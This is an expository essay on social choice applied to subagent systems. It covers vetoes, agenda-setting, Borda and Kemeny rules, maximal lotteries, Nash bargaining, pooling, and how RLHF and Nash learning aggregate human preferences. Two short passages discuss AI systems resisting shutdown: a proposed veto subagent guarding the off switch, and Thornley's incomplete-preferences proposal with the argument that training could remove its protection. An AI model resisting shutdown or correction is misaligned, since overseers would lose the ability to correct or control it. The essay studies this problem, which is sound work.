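A group with many options can avoid cycles without giving everyone a veto, but it must give at least one member a veto. If nobody had one, then for each member, all the others together could force a change that member opposed. A group of n members would then have n winning coalitions with no member common to all of them, so n options would be enough for a cycle. This argument assumes that the same coalitions win whichever two options the group is comparing. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb published a theorem about such vetoes in 1977, and Banks (1995), in *Acyclic social choice from finite sets*, derives it from a more general account of rules that avoid cycles.

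For the three subagents, we can add vetoes one at a time.

| Who must support a move | Moves that pass | Options the group would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Any two subagents | A to C, C to B, B to A | None |
| Subagent 1 and at least one other | C to B, B to A | A |
| Subagents 1 and 2 | C to B | A and B |
| All three | None | A, B and C |

A single veto breaks the cycle, but in favour of the subagent that holds it. If only subagent 1 has a veto, the group can move from C to B and from B to A, and then it stays at A, subagent 1's favourite. If subagents 1 and 2 both have vetoes, they form the same oligarchy as in the earlier illustration of Gibbard's theorem, and subagent 3 can't stop the group from leaving C. Giving everyone a veto treats the subagents equally, but then they can't agree on any change.

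The rule with one veto also leaves some power to the agenda setter. A can replace B, and B can replace C, but A can't replace C directly because only subagent 1 prefers A to C. A setter who wants to keep C can offer A and never mention B. This rule is acyclic, meaning it never produces a cycle of strict preferences, but it isn't transitive. Plott's path independence requires more than acyclicity, and Gibbard's theorem shows that the extra requirement leads to a full oligarchy.

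Dividing vetoes among subagents, so that each can block different changes, doesn't work well when there are many options. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) shows this for rules that avoid cycles and meet Arrow's conditions on unanimous preferences, on ignoring third options and on accepting any combination of rankings. Under such a rule, if there are more options than members, some member must have a veto over at least a certain share of the pairs of options. That share approaches 100% as the number of options grows.

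Concentrated power may be useful if the right member holds it. One reader of *Why Subagents?* suggested adding a subagent to an AI system that would veto any plan to stop people from switching the system off. Wentworth replied that somebody would still have to design a subagent that wanted to leave the off switch alone. The veto would give that subagent control over the rest of the system but wouldn't help anyone design it.

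### The power of the starting point

Higher thresholds also increase the number of options a group can't replace. Suppose 101 members vote on a budget, and their ideal amounts are 0, 1 million, 2 million and so on up to 100 million.

| Votes needed for a change | Budgets that no proposal can beat |
|---|---|
| 51 | 50 million only |
| 68 | 33 to 67 million |
| 81 | 20 to 80 million |
| 101 | 0 to 100 million |

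Under majority rule, the budget can move to 50 million from any starting point. If a change needs 81 votes, a budget that starts at 80 million stays there, even though 80 members want less and 20 want more, so whoever chose the first budget has in effect chosen all the later ones. Miller points out that a large set of unbeaten options also makes a group slow to respond when its members change their minds. If every member came to want 15 million more, a majority could raise a 50 million budget to 65 million, but under the 81-vote rule the budget wouldn't move.

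Supermajority requirements can shift power even when there is no status quo. In *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, Kwiek (2012) models a committee that votes repeatedly on two options until one has enough votes, where delay hurts everyone. Under simple majority rule, the median voter determines the result. If the committee needs a supermajority, that power moves to voters with more extreme views. Kwiek still doesn't conclude that simple majority is the best rule, because its result doesn't reflect how strongly the voters feel.

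A bad status quo also helps an agenda setter under unanimity. Suppose the roads-and-schools committee adopts unanimity after reaching the end of its path, at (−7.7, 2.25). If member 1 makes the next proposal, it can propose its own ideal point, (0, 0). The other two members accept, because (0, 0) is within 4 of each of their ideal points, while the status quo is 11.91 and 9.78 away. No later proposal can pass, because any move away from (0, 0) makes member 1 worse off. Member 2 or member 3 could have secured its own ideal point in the same way. Under majority rule, the other two members could later have outvoted whichever member proposed first.

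The pizza committee has the same weakness. A reader asked Wentworth whether the committee would choose pepperoni or mushrooms if it had neither. He replied that the answer depends on how the committee works internally, not just on its preferences. If the committee starts with plain cheese and the setter offers only mushrooms, it accepts them and won't swap them for pepperoni later. Unanimity therefore prevents draining, but the setter can still steer the outcome when the group can improve on its starting point in more than one way.

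Members can refuse the first offer and hold out for a better one, but they risk keeping a bad status quo, as GPT-4.1's representatives usually did under unanimity. They might do better with binding contracts, which Wentworth and David Lorell later proposed in *Why Not Subagents?*.

Foresight can entrench the status quo further. Suppose five members need four votes to make a change, and the status quo is S.

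| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Y, X, S |
| 4 | X, S, Y |
| 5 | S, Y, X |

If they vote sincerely, members 1 to 4 replace S with X, and then everyone except member 4 replaces X with Y, which is member 4's least favourite option. If member 4 foresees this, it votes against X, and S survives although four of the five members prefer X. Y can't replace S directly because only three members prefer Y to S. James Laing and Benjamin Slotznick described this kind of blocking in 1987 and observed it in experiments with people.

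A veto protects its holder against changes for the worse, but not against a bad starting point. If the three subagents start with A under unanimity, subagent 2 has its least favourite option and can never get another. Under majority rule, it could vote with subagent 3 to move to C. Members who expect a good starting point therefore have more reason to want vetoes than members who don't know where the group will start.

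## Adding up utilities, scoring, lotteries and bargaining

Vetoes and supermajorities prevent cycles by making it harder for a group to change its choice, which favors the option it starts with. A group can also avoid cycles by using more information than who wins each pairwise vote, such as how strongly members feel or how large each majority is. We can compare these rules by asking whether they can produce a cycle, whether the order of votes matters, whether someone can change the winner by adding or removing other options, and what the group has to know about its members.

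### Adding up utilities

The most direct rule multiplies each member's utility for an option by a weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Every option gets one number, so there are no cycles and the order of comparison makes no difference. The group also can't be money-pumped, because it accepts a move only if the total rises by more than the fee, and the changes in the total around a full circle add up to zero.

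The economist John Harsanyi gave this rule its best-known justification in 1955. His theorem assumes that each member, and the group as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

If two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, all the members are indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each member, and the group, the average of the two lotteries' expected utilities. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant preserves averages, so the group's utility must have that form.

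The theorem doesn't specify which weights to use. As Brandl and Brandt (2017) point out in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, it also applies to only one set of preferences at a time, so the weights could change when the preferences do. For the three subagents, equal weights give every option a total of 6. But we could write subagent 1's values as 30, 20 and 10 instead of 3, 2 and 1 without changing any of its choices, even between lotteries. A would then win with 33, against 24 for B and 15 for C, so whoever sets the scales can decide the result.

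One remedy is to score each member's worst option at 0 and its best at 1, but this makes the scale depend on which options are available. Suppose two members prefer Y to X and one prefers X to Y. With only these options, Y wins by 2 to 1. Now add Z, which everyone ranks last. The first two members score Y at 1 and X at 0.9, while the third scores X at 1 and Y at 0.1. X now wins by 2.8 to 2.1.

The missing utilities can't be worked out from comparisons alone. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that two populations can give identical results in pairwise comparisons but differ in which option has the higher total utility. Suppose someone who values X more than Y by d picks X with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). In one population, everyone values X more than Y by 0.21. In another, three-quarters value X more by 1 and a quarter value Y more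 by 4. X wins about 55% of comparisons in both, but the second population values Y more on average. Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can solve the problem, but only under further assumptions about how people's preferences vary.

### The Borda count

The Borda count needs only rankings. With m options, a member's first choice gets m − 1 points, the next gets m − 2, and so on down to 0. The totals can't form a cycle and there is no order of votes to manipulate, but the result depends heavily on which options are included.

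Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people choosing a colour.

| People | With two colours | With green added |
|---|---|---|
| Two | red, blue | red, green, blue |
| Three | blue, red | blue, red, green |

With two colours, blue wins by 3 points to 2. When someone adds green, red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, and everyone prefers red to green. But two people rank green between red and blue, so each of them now puts red two points ahead of blue instead of one.

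An agenda setter can exploit this to choose the winner by adding an option, even without control over the order of votes. The three subagents' rankings leave A, B and C tied at 3 points each. If the setter adds D, a slightly worse copy of A that every subagent ranks just below A, the totals become 6 for A, 5 for C, 4 for B and 3 for D. Adding a slightly worse copy of B instead would make B win, and adding one of C would make C win.

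Feld and Grofman (1988), in *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space*, describe a general method for helping option X against option Y under the Borda count. The agenda setter adds options that X beats by a much larger margin than Y does. They recommend the Borda count only where it is clear which options should be included.

They also extend the count to a space of options. For each member, they measure the size of the region that the member prefers to a given point, and the point with the smallest total wins. On an unbounded line, the winner is the median ideal point. On an unbounded plane with Euclidean preferences, it is the mean of the ideal points, so the roads-and-schools committee would choose the centre of its triangle.

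Removing some of the options can change which of the remaining ones wins. Suppose four people want a shop at kilometre 0 of a long road and three want it at kilometre 10. Kilometre 0 wins if the shop can go anywhere on the road, but kilometre 10 wins if only kilometres 0 to 15 are available, because the limit removes many sites that only the first four people preferred to kilometre 10.

A group could fix the scores once, using every option it might ever consider, and keep them when some options become unavailable. Brandl and Brandt discuss this version, which Amartya Sen called the broad Borda rule. Withdrawing an option then can't reorder the others, but members can complain that unavailable options affect the result, and someone still has to draw up the original list.

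### Counting all the pairwise votes at once

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed a rule in 1959 that keeps pairwise votes but counts them all together. It selects the ranking of all the options that agrees with the most individual preferences over pairs. If there is a Condorcet winner, it always comes first. For the three subagents, the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B each agree with five of the nine individual preferences, so they tie.

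The tie disappears when the majorities differ in size. Suppose nine members have these rankings.

| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Kemeny's rule ranks the options A, B, C, which goes against only the narrowest majority, C's over A. In the 2022 Oakland school board race, it would similarly have gone against Manigo's 46-vote lead over Hutchinson, making Hutchinson the winner.

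The order of voting has no effect under this rule, because the group counts every pair before it decides. The menu still matters, because without B the nine members would choose C over A by 5 to 4. A setter who wants A only has to make sure B is on the menu, even though B doesn't win.

Kemeny's rule is more robust than the Borda count in one respect, because removing the option it ranks last never reorders the rest. If the remaining options had a better order, putting the removed option back at the bottom would also improve on the original ranking of the full menu. In the colour example, by contrast, removing last-placed green changes the Borda winner from red to blue.

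Methods that evaluate all the options at once also need the full list of options in advance. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, study a committee that interviews job candidates one at a time. After each interview, the committee must keep its current choice or switch to the new candidate, and it cannot return to anyone it has rejected.

They measure how much worse the outcome can be when a committee decides this way, using a model where members and candidates are points and members prefer nearer candidates. The committee sees only rankings, so it may choose badly even when all the candidates are available at once. In that case, the best possible guarantee without randomising is that the winner's total distance from the members is at most 3 times the lowest available. When candidates arrive in sequence, no rule that avoids randomising can guarantee less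 than √13 times the lowest total, about 3.6, for committees of every size, even with only three candidates. Ghasemi and colleagues give a rule for any number of candidates that guarantees at most about 4.2 times the lowest total.

### Maximal lotteries

A group whose majority preferences form a cycle can also choose at random, using probabilities derived from the voting margins.

Imagine a game in which two players each name an option. If the first player names x and the second names y, the first player's score is the number of members who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. The second player gets the negative of that score, so the game is zero-sum. For the three subagents, the first player's scores are as follows.

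| First player names | Second names A | Second names B | Second names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| C | +1 | −1 | 0 |

This is the game of rock, paper, scissors. Any single option loses to another, but a player can choose at random. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of naming A, B and C. To avoid losing on average, whatever the opponent names, the player needs

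- c − b ≥ 0 against A,
- a − c ≥ 0 against B,
- b − a ≥ 0 against C.

Together these give c ≥ b ≥ a ≥ c, so all three probabilities must be one third. This is the group's maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats on average.

Such a lottery exists for every finite menu. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each player in a finite zero-sum game has a best random strategy, which guarantees a minimum average score whatever the opponent does. This game is symmetric, so neither player can guarantee more than the other, and the guaranteed score must be zero. A strategy that never averages below zero is an unbeaten lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1.

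As Brandl and Brandt note, the equal lottery over A, B and C isn't strictly better than any other lottery in this example. It is unbeaten because it ties with all of them.

When three options form a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The nine members' margins are 3 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 1 for C over A, so A gets 5/9, B gets 1/9 and C gets 3/9. If one member who prefers C to A reversed that preference, A would beat both others and its probability would rise to 1. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) examines this sensitivity to small changes in a population, and proposes lotteries that protect against the worst case among several plausible populations.

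The probabilities can also be shares of time or money. In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates consider four plans for dividing a national budget. Majorities prefer plan A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10 and C to A by 10. The maximal lottery is 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C, with no weight on the fourth plan. Blending the plans in those proportions gives 25% of the budget to education, 26.7% to transport, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military. This treats a blend of plans like a lottery between them, so it ignores diminishing returns and how one department's spending affects another's.

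Changing which options are available can change the lottery. With only A and B, the three subagents would choose A for certain. Adding C creates the cycle and raises B's probability from zero to one third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as independent of irrelevant options in a probabilistic sense, but that doesn't stop a new option from raising another's chances. Removing an option has no effect if its probability was zero.

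Picking a member at random and following its ranking avoids this problem. Adding an option never raises the probability of an existing one, a property Ghasemi and colleagues call regularity. A group can therefore apply a regular rule to options that arrive one at a time. For example, if a new option lowers an existing option's probability from 1/2 to 1/3, a group holding the existing option keeps it two-thirds of the time and otherwise switches to the new one.

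### Fishburn's theory and Arrow's conditions

Peter Fishburn, who had called transitivity an unreasonable demand on groups, developed a utility theory without it in 1982. Ordinary utility theory gives each option a number u(x). Fishburn's gives each pair a number φ(x, y), which is positive if the chooser prefers x to y, and φ(y, x) is always −φ(x, y). For lotteries p and q, it takes the average over everything they might produce:

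φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y).

If φ(x, y) is u(x) − u(y), this is ordinary expected utility and there are no cycles. Other forms of φ allow cycles, but the minimax theorem still guarantees an unbeaten lottery. The table of voting margins is one such φ, with the group as the chooser.

In a 2020 *Econometrica* paper, Brandl and Brandt used this theory to prove a positive version of Arrow's theorem. They assume there are at least five options, let the group choose any lottery over them, and don't require its preferences to be transitive. They keep Arrow's conditions on unanimous preferences and third options, and require equal treatment of all members. If preferences fit Fishburn's theory and members may rank the options in any way, exactly one rule meets these conditions. It adds up the members' φ values, each of which is 1, 0 or −1, and so compares lotteries by their voting margins. *Consistent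 Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) adapts a separate justification of maximal lotteries to finite groups of voters. One condition is that if two groups would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it too.

The 2020 result restricts how members feel about lotteries. They must prefer whichever lottery is likelier to give them the better option, no matter how much better. This can make a single member's preferences cyclic. Suppose a member ranks four options A, B, C, D and compares three lotteries:

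- p gives C for certain.
- q gives A with probability 2/5 and D with probability 3/5.
- r gives B with probability 3/5 and D with probability 2/5.

The member prefers p to q, because q gives D three times out of five. It prefers q to r, because q does better than r 10 times out of 25 and worse only 9 times. It prefers r to p, because r gives B three times out of five.

*Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* points out that allowing lotteries can even create a cycle, with just three voters, if members compare lotteries by expected utility and then vote by majority rule.

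| Voter | A | B | C | Coin toss between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Among the original options, B beats A and C, and A beats C. Adding the coin toss creates a cycle, because the coin toss beats B with the votes of voters 1 and 2, B beats A, and A beats the coin toss with the votes of voters 1 and 3. The benefit of a maximal lottery therefore depends on comparing lotteries by the margins as well as on allowing chance.

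Brandl and Brandt respond to the money-pump argument by saying that a group with access to every lottery can choose an unbeaten one and then decline all further offers. This works for the three subagents as long as they treat the lottery as their final decision, because any replacement would at best tie with it, and paying a fee would make the replacement worse. But once the draw has produced A, a majority would pay to swap A for C, so the group has to refuse further votes after the draw. It also has to adopt the lottery to begin with. If it already holds A and considers offers one at a time, the equal lottery only ties with A, whereas C beats A.

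### Training language models on people's preferences

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of responses, so that it gives higher scores to the responses people prefer. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. When people disagree, the reward model combines their preferences, even if nobody chose a rule for doing so.

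The standard method ranks responses much as the Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to score each response, the reward model ranks responses by how often a random person prefers them to a random alternative. This is because the best-fitting model predicts each response's actual win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted rate. If the developer first replaces people's individual answers with the majority's answer on each pair, the model instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many alternatives they beat.

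The menu here is the set of responses that the developer collected. A language model can phrase one answer in many ways, and these near-copies can change the scores, as the extra copy of A did for the subagents. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer must decide which responses count as close. They also report that a reward model that scores responses using a limited set of features can rank one response below another that everyone likes less, which violates unanimity.

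Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, avoids the single score. It aims for a model whose responses people would prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this target is a maximal lottery for a single prompt. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also draws this link.

To test the difference, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 artificial comparisons for each set of preferences. With only red and blue as options, the RLHF model and the model trained towards a maximal lottery both nearly always chose blue. When green was added, the RLHF model switched to red, as the Borda count predicts, while the maximal-lottery model stayed with blue. When the preferences formed a cycle, the RLHF model settled on green,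 although the preferences gave no reason to favour it over the other two colours. The maximal-lottery model named each colour about a third of the time.

This kind of mixing occurs only when no response is a Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves this for Nash learning, and shows that the mixture must contain at least three responses if there are no ties. A maximal lottery therefore doesn't represent everyone in proportion to their numbers, so the model never had to answer red even though two of the five people wanted it.

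Maximal lotteries have another advantage when developers care about total utility but see only comparisons. Suppose people's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and their choices become more reliable as a number η grows. Halpern and colleagues report that, for large η, the best total can be up to about η/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves. No rule that gets a single comparison from each person can guarantee better. For RLHF without any limit on how far the model may change, the best total in the worst case is at least about η times what RLHF achieves.

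Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, which also changes the lottery that training aims for. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that a method without this penalty reaches the original target, provided that some target lottery gives every response a positive probability. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that training tries too few kinds of response. In experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its method did better than the RLHF and Nash-learning methods in the comparison.

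Benchmark gains from a practical version of Direct Nash Optimization are weak evidence of how it handles cyclic preferences, because it chooses its training pairs by scoring each response, and scores can't form a cycle. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) found that this version raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%. These were single runs from 2024, and GPT-4o both rated the training responses and judged the final ones. The practical version also lacks the original's mathematical guarantees.

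### Nash bargaining

The mathematician John Nash, whose idea of equilibrium gives Nash learning its name, also proposed a rule for bargaining in 1950. It starts from a fallback, which is what each member gets if they don't agree. The group then chooses the option or lottery that maximises the product of the members' gains over the fallback,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

where uᵢ is member i's utility and dᵢ is its fallback. Only outcomes that leave nobody below their fallback count.

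Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The outcome can't be Pareto-dominated, and members in identical positions must get the same utility. The outcome must not depend on the units or zero point of a member's utilities. Removing options that the group would not have chosen must not affect the outcome, provided the fallback stays the same.

The rule therefore needs no common scale. If we multiply subagent 1's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times larger and the best option stays the best. The product also favours equal gains. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. For one person from each half, the utilities add up to 4 under either response, but their product is 4 for the first and 3 for the second.

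If the three subagents get nothing without an agreement, the product of the subagents' utilities is 6 for each of A, B and C. A lottery with equal chances is worth 2 to each subagent, for a product of 8, the highest possible. Bargaining leads to the same lottery as the voting margins, but for a different reason.

The result now depends on the fallback as much as it depended on the menu under the Borda count. If subagent 1 could get 0.6 without an agreement and the others still got nothing, the best lottery would be about 53% A, 33% B and 13% C. It would be worth 2.4 to subagent 1 and 1.8 to each of the others, so all three would gain 1.8. If the fallback is A, subagent 1 can't gain from any change, and the group stays at A as it would under unanimity.

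### Logarithmic pooling

The neural-network model of Lee and colleagues also multiplies. The whole system's probability for an outcome o is

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ,

where Pᵢ(o) is the probability that subagent i gives to o, the weights β add up to 1, and Z makes the pooled probabilities do so. This is logarithmic pooling. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so it also resembles Harsanyi's rule, with the logarithm of a subagent's probability as its utility. Many neural networks combine parts in this way, because they add up scores before converting the total into probabilities.

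The ratio between two outcomes' pooled probabilities depends only on the ratios that the subagents give them. Adding a new outcome therefore leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged, as long as the subagents' own ratios stay the same. A subagent can nearly veto an outcome by giving it a tiny probability. If two subagents have equal weights and one gives an outcome a probability of one in a million, that outcome can't have more than about a thousandth of its usual weight in the product.

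Lee and colleagues ask when every subagent gains from joining. They count a subagent as gaining if the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to outcomes is higher when outcomes follow the pooled distribution than when they follow the subagent's own distribution.

With only two possible outcomes, two subagents that disagree can't both gain from pooling, because the pooled probability lies between theirs. If they favour the same outcome, the more confident subagent sees its favourite become less likely. If they favour different outcomes, both favourites become less likely.

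With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose two subagents with equal weights hold these distributions.

| Outcome | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 80% | 90.2% |
| Y | 19% | 1% | 4.9% |
| Z | 1% | 19% | 4.9% |

Each subagent's average rises from −0.540 to −0.509. The subagents share a favourite outcome, and pooling makes it more likely by making the outcomes they disagree on less likely.

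Lee and colleagues also prove that some sets of subagents can't all gain under any positive weights. No subagent gains from joining a pool that makes all outcomes equally likely. This applies to the three subagents if each gives its options probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in order of preference. With equal weights, their pool gives each option a probability of one third, and all three do worse than they would alone.

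Linear pooling, which averages the probabilities directly, can never benefit one subagent without harming another. An average of several distributions is at least as uncertain as the individual distributions are on average, so the weighted total of the gains can't be positive. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to picking one subagent at random and letting it decide.

These results assume that a subagent wants the outcomes it makes likely. They also measure the subagent's gain relative to acting alone, whereas Nash bargaining measures it relative to a fallback that all the members share.

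### The rules compared

The answers below assume that the group applies each rule to a complete menu and treats the result as final. The menu column is about adding or removing losing options.

| Rule | Can it cycle? | Does the order of votes matter? | Can the rest of the menu change the winner? | What must the group know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of utilities | No | No | Only if the scales depend on the menu | Utilities on a common scale, and weights |
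| Borda count | No | No | Yes, even through an option that comes last | Every member's full ranking |
| Kemeny's rule | No | No | Yes, but not by removing the last-ranked option | The votes on every pair |
| Maximal lottery | Yes, but some lottery is always unbeaten | No | Yes, unless the option's probability is zero | The margin on every pair |
| Nash bargaining | No | No | Only if it changes the fallback | Utilities on separate scales, and the fallback |
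| Logarithmic pooling | No | No | Not if the subagents' own ratios stay the same | Every subagent's probabilities, and weights |

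## What would make a voting system change its rule

A group that loses money in a majority cycle can stop the loss without switching to a scoring rule or a lottery. It can keep majority voting, remember which options it has held, and refuse to pay to return to any of them. The three subagents would then pay at most two fees, but the agenda setter would still decide where they stop. If they start at A, the setter can leave them there by making no offer, move them to C with one offer, or move them to B with two.

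When the options are points in a space, the setter can also get round the rule by selling the group a point very close to one it has given up. To prevent this, the group can refuse any option that every member likes less, after fees, than something the group has given up. The roads-and-schools committee would then have refused the third proposal on its path, because all three members preferred the starting point. Every point it could reach from the centre would be within 2.31 of at least one member, and so within 4.62 of the centre, whereas the original path reached 9.76.

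A repair to majority rule may not last if a majority can undo it. In the upfront pump, foresighted subagents pay 0.1 each to keep A. Memory doesn't stop this, because they have never given A up. If they also ban paying for what they already have, they accept B in the next vote. Subagents 1 and 3 then get 2 and 1 from B, when they could have had 2.9 and 1.9 by paying the fee and keeping A, so a majority would vote to lift the ban.

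### Contracts between members with vetoes

Nobody can money-pump Wentworth's committees, which require unanimity, but the committees may miss gains. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that members with vetoes have a reason to sign contracts that turn the committee into a single utility maximiser. Wentworth took the opposite view in *Why Subagents?*, but Nate Soares later persuaded him that incomplete preferences leave a better strategy unused.

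In their example, John and David have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David likes anchovy more than either topping and John likes it less than either, so one of them vetoes any swap between anchovy and another topping. No utility function fits these choices, because anchovy would need to have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni.

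John could agree to stop vetoing moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David could do the same for moves from anchovy to pepperoni. Whether both gain depends on which offers they get. Suppose a quarter of the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and the rest of the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
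|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 75% | 0% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Both always give way | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| John always gives way, David with probability 1/3 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 1.5 | 2.75 |

David loses if both always give way, because he has to give way three times as often as John. The last contract fixes this with a random draw when they sign. The chance of anchovy stays the same, and the 25% chance of mushroom becomes a 25% chance of pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom.

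Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is possible whenever a group prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. One concession makes the third option more frequent and the other makes it less frequent, so the two probabilities can be chosen to leave its frequency unchanged. The members can keep signing contracts until no such cases remain, and a utility function then describes the group's preferences.

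The draw may leave David with his veto. The committee then prefers both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between them, so a utility function can rate them equally. But if someone offers pepperoni with a free drink and David still prefers anchovy, the preferential gap reappears and the two members need another contract.

The argument assumes that John and David expect the same offers. Suppose David expects the two kinds of offer equally often, while John expects to give way five times as often as David. John then wants David's probability of giving way to be more than 2.5 times his own, but David won't accept more than twice John's, so no contract of this kind suits both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might overcome such disagreements.

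The contract also has to be enforceable, because David will want his veto back when the committee has anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. The members need foresight when they sign, but in the example they trade without it, never accepting a worse pizza in the hope of swapping it for a better one. Wentworth and Lorell think it makes sense to assume foresight at signing but not during trading if a designer, evolution or training sets the preferences in advance. If the members also look ahead while trading, the value of each pizza depends on the time left and on what they learn, so the contract has to specify how they will respond to both.

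Even then, the members may not agree on which contract to sign. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, there may be no way to arrange every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Subagents with private information could face the same problem. Writing contracts may also take time and effort.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. This dispute matters for his proposal because the protection may disappear if contracts or training fill the gaps in a system's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such proposals must get around their argument. Memory can stop a system with incomplete preferences from taking losses, but it doesn't remove the incentive they describe, which comes from missed gains.

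### Choosing where to stop

The three subagents already have a majority preference between every pair of options, so there is no missing preference for a contract to fill in. To get a consistent ranking, they have to overrule one of the preferences they have. All three would gain if the fees ended, but they would have to choose which option to stop at, and majority voting on that choice produces the same cycle.

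An equal lottery over the three options avoids picking a favourite. It is worth 2 to each subagent if the group charges no fees and treats the draw as final. The table compares it with going round the cycle starting from A, with a fee of 0.1 per move.

| Outcome | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no fees | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A after one round | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| A after three rounds | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
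| A after four rounds | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Equal lottery, no fees | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Subagents 2 and 3 prefer the lottery to even one round. Subagent 1 likes A best, but it also prefers the lottery if it foresees that the alternative is four rounds. Once it has paid for those rounds, it can't recover the fees, so if it expects no more of them, it again compares 3 for A with 2 for the lottery.

A setter who understands this can keep the total fees below 1 per member. Subagent 1 then has no reason to accept the lottery, and if changing the rule requires unanimity, the old rule stays in place. Higher fees would make all three subagents willing to change the rule, but would also widen the range of agreements that leave everyone better off than they are under the cycle, so the members would have more to disagree about.

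Majority voting over lotteries can also cycle, just as voting over the options does. If the subagents care about their average value, a lottery with 40% A and 60% B beats the equal lottery, because it is worth 2.4 to subagent 1 and 2.2 to subagent 2. That lottery loses to one with 40% C and 60% B, which loses to one with 40% A and 60% C, which in turn loses to the lottery with 40% A and 60% B.

Voting on rules can succeed when the choice is narrow enough. *Redistribution with Needs* (2024) notes that majority cycles would normally make a vote on how to redistribute resources inconclusive, but it identifies three families of rules within which some rule is always unbeaten. If the subagents let someone draw up such a short list, though, that person sets the agenda for the choice of rule.

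### Who wants the rule to change

The subagents have a reason to change the rule if they notice that it leaves them worse off. A loss of 0.1 per move is easy to miss, and each subagent wins two votes out of three, so one that judges the rule by how often it wins may think the rule works well. It would see the loss if it added up its gains and losses over a whole cycle.

A developer who sees the same accounts can impose a new rule without the subagents' agreement. For three models that keep rewriting one user's program, the new rule could simply average their scores. Training can also change the rule without any agreement. The usual method for neural networks adjusts the whole system to reduce a measured error, so if every switch reduces the system's reward, training favours versions that switch less. But this depends on losses that occur during training, so a system that never encountered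 a seller of swaps in training, and lost no reward by switching, would have had no pressure to switch less.

A member who controls the agenda may want to keep the old rule, because the fees that push the others towards a new one are its income. Suppose subagent 1 sets the agenda and collects the fees. Its own fee comes back to it, so it gains 0.2 on each move, 0.1 from each of the other two. After four rounds back to A, it has a total of 5.4, counting the 3 that A is worth to it, while the others have −0.2 and 0.8. The equal lottery would give subagent 1 only 2.

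Exploiters may also be rare, and a group that seldom meets one can keep a defective rule for a long time with little harm.

### When exploiters compete

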